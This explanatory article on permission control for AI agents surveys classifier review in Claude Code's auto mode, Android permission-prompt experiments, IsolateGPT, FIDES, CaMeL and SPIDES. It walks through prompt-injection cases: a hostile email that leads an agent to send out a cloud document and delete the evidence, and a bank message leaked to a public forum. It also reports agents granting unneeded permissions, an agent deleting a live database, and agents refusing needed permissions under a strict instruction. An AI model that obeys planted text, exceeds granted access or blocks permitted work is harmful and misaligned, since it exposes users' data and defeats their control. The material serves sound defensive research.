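Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

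Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison with OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar mode called Auto-review. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

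This is poor evidence that Claude's reviewer is better than OpenAI's. Without automatic review, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded without review, and OpenAI's reviewer cut that rate by about 70%. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since the test.

### Agents that answer the phone's prompts

An agent that operates a phone by reading the screen and tapping buttons can encounter the same permission prompts as a person. If it taps "Allow", the app gets access, and the operating system receives no indication that the user never saw the prompt.

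*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes how four models handled permission prompts in 1,072 trials. In each trial, an agent worked on an ordinary task in one of five Android apps and saw a permission prompt at the third step. Some tasks needed the permission, as when Clock requested notifications so an alarm could go off. Others did not, as when Clock requested the microphone so the user could stop alarms by voice. In those cases the agent should have refused or left the decision to the user.

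The researchers then repeated the trials with an instruction to identify the task, identify the permission, decide whether the task strictly needs it, and refuse if it doesn't.

| Model | Needed permissions granted | Unneeded permissions granted | Needed, with the four steps | Unneeded, with the four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
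| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 16.2% | 0% |

The instruction almost eliminated unneeded grants, but the agents then refused most of the permissions they needed. A shorter reminder to check whether the task required the permission worked better for Gemini, which still granted 94% of needed permissions and cut unneeded grants to 22.7%. The reminder worked less well for GPT-5. Newer models may be better at both granting needed permissions and refusing unneeded ones.

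A separate experiment tested the effect of the app's name. While working in Calendar, the agents saw requests that were identical except for the app they named, which was either Calendar or a music app, PiMusic. The agents granted 26 of 32 requests from Calendar and none of the 32 from PiMusic. It is sensible to suspect a music app that interrupts a calendar task, but the agents relied heavily on the name, which the app's developer chooses.

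During a PiMusic task, the agents granted 9 of 32 requests from Calendar and 12 of 32 from PiMusic, so they did not simply trust Calendar more. In another test, Calendar asked for the user's contacts to share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar. The four models together granted this request 6 times out of 41 during a music task and 43 times out of 56 during a calendar task. The match between the name and the task seems to have mattered more than the odd reason.

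None of these prompts came from an attacker. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) found that text planted in a web page can also lead browser agents to approve access the user never requested. A check outside the agent, based on the user's task, stopped these approvals.

### Separating the task from the authorisation

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* suggests, but does not test, a design in which one part of the system does the task and another decides on permissions. The second part would approve only low-risk requests of a kind testers had already checked, and leave unclear or excessive ones to the user.

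Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that is separate from the agent and doesn't read the agent's explanations. When Anthropic gave the classifier those explanations and tool results, it did worse at catching actions that went too far. This provides some support for using a separate reviewer and giving it less information than the agent has.

But the reviewer still needs to know something about the task. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for. For example, a reviewer deciding whether a booking tool should get a phone number has to know that the user wants to book a restaurant table.

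This leaves open whether a separate reviewer would avoid the mistakes the agents made on phones. The agents may have granted Calendar's odd request because they were trying to finish a calendar task. If so, a reviewer with no task to finish should do better. Or knowing about the task may have been enough to make the request look normal, in which case a separate reviewer who knew about it would make the same mistake. Researchers could test this by giving the same prompts and task descriptions to models that only judge the permission.

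Separation also does little if the reviewer passes too many decisions to people who approve them without reading. It works best when the reviewer can refuse and the agent can try another way, as in auto mode. For the most harmful actions, even a 7% miss rate is too high, and a limit that ordinary software enforces is safer than a second model's judgement.

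## Enforcing limits outside the model

A phone can enforce a refused permission because the operating system keeps apps isolated. Android runs each app under its own system identity and in its own process, so an app can't open another app's private files or read the location hardware directly. To get the location, an app has to request it from a system service, which first checks whether the user granted permission.

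Older desktop systems ran every program with all of the user's privileges. Wu, Roesner and colleagues argue in *IsolateGPT* (2024) that agents are at a similarly early stage, because tools from different developers share one memory and can influence each other through it.

### Why agents are harder to contain

A phone keeps an app's code separate from the text the app displays, but an agent's model receives instructions and outside text in one stream, which makes prompt injection possible.

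Agents also tend to act with the user's authority. An agent in a logged-in browser looks just like the user to the email service. Sharma and Grossman describe most current access as all or nothing. In their example, an agent that has to find room for a meeting deletes existing calendar events. Read-only access to the calendar would prevent this.

Even well-chosen permissions can reveal more than the user intended. An agent allowed to read only this week's calendar can still learn about next week from an event marked "weekly". Sharma and Grossman therefore describe access control as "necessary but insufficient". The problem grows when an agent can use the output of one permitted tool as the input to another.

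### Sandboxes and walls between tools

A sandbox, the closest equivalent to a phone's isolation of apps, confines the agent to certain folders, programs and network connections. Wang and colleagues contrast Codex, which ran in a container without network access, with the coding agent Aider, which had no sandbox. An agent without a network connection cannot send a secret key to anyone, whatever text it has read, but it cannot look up documentation or book a table either.

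How well a sandbox protects a system depends on its settings. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an overly broad sandbox that let the agent write to the live system during development work.

IsolateGPT separates tools by giving each one its own copy of the model and its own memory. A central program, the hub, passes requests between them. The hub plans the job from the user's request before any tool runs. If one tool then tries to use another, the hub prompts the user, and it adds a warning if the request doesn't fit the plan.

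In one test, a hostile email contained instructions for the agent to send out a document from the user's cloud drive. Without isolation, the agent sent the document, then deleted the emails that would have revealed the theft, whereas isolation kept the email tool from reaching the drive without the user's consent. Another test had no attacker. The user had given a medical tool information about heart surgery, and the agent without isolation passed it on to a flight-booking tool whose request for personal information was vague.

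The researchers also ran 1,598 attacks from an extended benchmark. About 20% succeeded without isolation. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission prompt, and each prompt carried a warning. Even a user who approved every prompt would therefore have been safer with isolation, but still exposed to a substantial number of attacks.

IsolateGPT completed ordinary tasks as accurately as the system without isolation. It added less than 30% to the running time for three-quarters of requests, but requests that used several tools took 65 seconds on average instead of 30. A sample of requests cost 1.85 times as much with isolation. The tests used GPT-4, so the times and prices are out of date, but running a separate model for each tool will still require extra computation.

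A limit enforced outside the model can also separate the wrong things. Browsers have long kept websites apart with the same-origin policy, which limits how code from one site can interact with another. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested SOPGuard, a defence that applies this idea to browser agents by asking the user before data crosses between sites. They built 28 linked websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Between 53% and 73% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, partly because one site can hold both private messages and public comments. Of the ordinary tasks, 22 required moving data between sites.

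### Rules that ordinary code can check

Ordinary code can enforce a fixed rule, such as "read only files in the project folder", without a model having to interpret it. The code checks each tool call against the rule, as in Progent, so hostile text cannot influence the decision to allow or block the call.

Someone still has to write the rules. Wang and colleagues report that a language model writing them for a system called AgentSpec produced only 71% of the necessary ones. Many products instead let users write instructions in ordinary language, as in the CLAUDE.md file that Claude Code reads. This is easier, but if the agent's own model interprets the instructions, they are requests rather than limits.

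Rules about individual calls also miss harm from combining them. Suppose a user lets an agent read their email and post on a public neighbourhood forum. The user types, "See if the restaurant has replied about parking. If not, ask on the forum." The inbox also contains a stranger's email with hidden instructions to post the latest message from the user's bank. The agent reads the stranger's email, fetches the bank's message and posts it. The user has permitted both reading email and posting, so a rule that checks each call separately allows the whole sequence.

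### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control would stop this leak by tracking where data came from and who may receive it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, a system that gives each piece of data two labels. One marks the data as untrusted if an outsider could have written it. The other lists who may read it, which for an email can be the sender and recipients.

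When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is. Only people on both lists may read it:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

The user and the stranger may read the stranger's email, and the user and the bank may read the bank's message. Only the user may read both, so only the user may read anything the agent writes after reading both messages.

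Before a tool sends data d to a set of recipients R, ordinary code checks whether

the decision to send was trusted, or R ⊆ readers(d).

The symbol ⊆ means that every recipient must be a permitted reader. Posting on a public forum makes everyone a recipient, so the bank's message fails the second condition. It also fails the first, because the agent decided to post after reading a stranger's text. The software blocks the call or asks the user.

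| What the agent tries to do | Is the decision trusted? | Who may read the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post the bank's message after reading the stranger's email | No | The user | Blocked |
| Reply to Alice after reading only her email | No | The user and Alice | Allowed |
| Post the restaurant's directions because the user asked for this, without the planning model reading them | Yes | The user and the restaurant | Allowed |

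The reply to Alice is safe in this sense because it can reveal only what she was already allowed to read. The last row shows why the rule has two conditions, since without the first, users could never choose to publish something private. FIDES requires a trusted decision for actions such as payments and deletions, which can do harm even if no data leaks.

The check would block the forum post however cleverly the stranger had worded the email, because it does not have to recognise an attack. But it needs correct labels, which can be hard to get. Costa and colleagues note, for example, that people may have shared an email more widely than its address lines show.

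### Planning without reading untrusted text

These rules would severely limit an ordinary agent, because once the model had read a single email from outside, all its later decisions would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids much of this problem by showing the planning model a placeholder instead of the text.

If the user asks to receive their three latest emails on Slack, the planning model can pass the placeholder to the Slack tool without reading the emails. If the user wants a summary, a second, quarantined model reads the emails and writes one. This model cannot call tools, and FIDES stores its summary behind another placeholder.

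For some tasks, the plan depends on what the untrusted data contains. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any email requests a meeting. The quarantined model can return yes or no, and the planner sees only that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names, and the planner passes them to the calendar without seeing them. An untrusted email has now technically influenced the plan, so the platform has to make an exception for yes-or-no answers. That seems reasonable, because a single yes or no leaves almost no room for an instruction.

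A hostile email could still make the quarantined model write an empty summary or extract the wrong date. The design limits what the attacker can make the agent do, but it doesn't guarantee that the content is right.

CaMeL, another system of this kind, separates planning from processing untrusted data more strictly. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes the plan from the user's request, a second processes untrusted data without access to tools, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before every tool call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES lets the planner read the data behind a placeholder, but then treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted.

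All these systems rely on the tools and their descriptions being trustworthy, so they do not replace review or pinning. They also do not stop an agent from booking the wrong Friday by mistake.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the set of everyday tasks that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Against FIDES with placeholders but no rules, 21 still succeeded, because the planner sometimes opened a placeholder and followed the instructions inside. With the rules switched on, no attacks succeeded.

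The price was high. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them, using GPT-4o.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with flow rules | FIDES with flow rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Some of these failures were intended, because several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o mixed up the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

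The SPIDES tests are a better guide to current performance. SPIDES applies information-flow control to browser agents. Users list the websites they trust, and the operators of those sites label each part of a page. A shop, for example, can mark its prices as trusted and customer reviews as untrusted. Software then hides untrusted and private parts from the model and checks each click, navigation or form entry.

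For most of the attacks, Zverev and colleagues simulated the worst case by replacing the model's next actions with the attacker's once hostile text reached the model. Under these conditions, between 57% and 96% of attacks succeeded against agents without a defence, and none succeeded against SPIDES.

| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
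| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

The two Opus results make SPIDES look better than it is, because Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped the undefended agents on some tasks involving passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding that material. With the other three models, SPIDES lost between 5 and 11 percentage points, far less than FIDES lost with GPT-4o, though the tasks were different.

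SPIDES roughly doubled the cost of a task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42, depending on the model. It also needed an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task. The researchers assumed that users always answered these requests correctly, but real users would probably approve some attacks.

The zero also depends on the labels. The researchers built and labelled the test websites themselves, but real operators would have to label every page and keep the labels up to date. SPIDES records which websites may receive data, but not always which people on a site may see it, so it could miss a leak from a private message to a public comment on the same site.

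### What 21 proposals leave out

Michael and Roesner judged the 21 research proposals in their survey by three aims. The first is low effort for the user, for example because the system accepts rules in ordinary language. The second is a formal specification, which states the permissions precisely enough to analyze mathematically. The third is deterministic enforcement, so the same action under the same rules always gets the same decision.

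Twelve proposals kept user effort low, 11 had some formal specification, and 12 enforced their rules deterministically. No proposal fully achieved all three. Among the 12 low-effort proposals, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal specifications, but none had both. Low effort and formal specification conflict because a formal rule has to spell out what people can leave unsaid in ordinary language.

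Michael and Roesner consider AC4A and PRUDENTIA the closest to meeting all three. AC4A lacks a full formal definition, and PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues' extension of FIDES, relies on prompts to the user. No one had proved that the code enforcing the rules was correct, even though this code is a small part of an agent and a sensible place to start.

Commercial products are further behind. Of the 21 agent systems that Wang and colleagues compared, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, but none let users label data as trusted or untrusted. They think such labels don't match how people think about their data. That is a good reason not to make users write the labels, but an email service already records who received a message and could supply the label. SPIDES takes this approach with websites, though it shifts the effort to their operators.

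### Do strict limits make agents useless?

People use agents to handle situations nobody planned for, and fixed rules seem to remove that ability. In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that a choice between allowing and refusing is too rigid. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask for a summary of a confidential financial report. The manager gets the figures and client names, while the analyst gets a general overview without them, which is more useful than a refusal.

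The example is persuasive, but the paper is a proposal without measurements, and judging what the analyst should see would require a model that can make mistakes. Li, Huang and colleagues partly accept this, since they want to combine such a model with formal rules.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that critics should compare strict limits with approval prompts, because agents that can do serious harm already stop to ask for approval. They therefore measure how much an agent can do before it has to stop. In their tests on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24% of tasks without help from the user, while FIDES completed 50% and PRUDENTIA 59%. By this measure, the rules made the agent more independent, because software could clear many actions that would otherwise have needed a prompt.

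PRUDENTIA does better than FIDES because its planner has access to the rules and can avoid breaking them. The planner must also give a reason for opening a placeholder, and it can prompt the user to vouch for a piece of text. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. With another model, o4-mini, this approach reduced the number of approvals across the whole benchmark from 37 to 19, while the share of tasks completed fell from 76% to 73%.

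But vouching for text is riskier than approving an action, because a hostile email that the user vouches for can influence everything the agent does next, while a wrongly approved payment loses only that payment. The count of approvals doesn't reflect this difference because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would catch attacks.

How much flexibility an agent loses depends mainly on its work. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks and found that the agent's next step depended on what it learned along the way in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. An agent that mostly files, forwards and summarises should lose little flexibility under strict limits, but one that pays whatever invoices arrive will need exceptions or frequent approval.

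*APPA* (2026) describes a program outside the model that responds to a blocked call by looking for permitted ways to continue, such as completing a missing step or getting approval from someone authorized to give it. Any exception applies only to that call.

### After something goes wrong

Suppose the bank's message reaches the forum despite all this. The user can delete the post, but not copies that other people made. The remaining measures can keep the damage from growing.

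| Measure | What it can stop | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| An access token expires | Later use of that token | Anything copied or changed before then |
| The user revokes access | New calls to the user's account | Messages already sent and data the developer already has |
| The platform removes the tool | New installations, and existing ones if the platform controls them | Use through direct connections, or data on the developer's server |
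| A log records each call | Nothing directly, but it shows what needs repair | The harm it records |

Short token lifetimes and revocation work best together. A token that lasts an hour is much safer than one that lasts a year, but an hour is long enough to copy a mailbox. Many services also issue a second, longer-lasting token for getting new ones automatically, so the user has to revoke that as well. Some services check tokens without consulting a central record, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires.

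Revoking a permission should take effect while the agent is running. Of the six proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey that clearly let users change or withdraw permissions, two allow it only between sessions, which is little help if the agent is doing damage halfway through a long job. Two other proposals turn the user's answers into lasting rules but offer no way to reverse them. Withdrawing access at the email service is more dependable because it doesn't require the agent to comply.

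Phone platforms can sometimes delete an app remotely. Google did this in March 2011, after malicious apps got into its store and onto people's phones. It also sent an update to reverse the apps' changes, but it could not recover the device identifiers the apps had already sent to the attackers. An agent platform can similarly disconnect a remote tool, but the developer's server will still hold whatever the agent sent it.

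A tool's text may also remain in the agent after the tool is removed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that a hostile instruction can persist in an agent's stored memory. After an attack, the platform should therefore clear or restore anything the agent saved while the tool was connected.

A useful log would help establish when trouble started by recording each call, the version of the tool, where the data came from, who received it and whether a person, a rule or a model approved the call. The log should be out of the agent's reach so that a misled agent cannot alter it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn about insiders who misuse logs, and recommend dividing sensitive duties between people. Copying every email in full would create another store of private data to protect, so it is often better to record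 only which message the agent read.

With such a log, the user could find out that the agent had posted the bank's message, and the platform could warn other people whose agents had read the same email.
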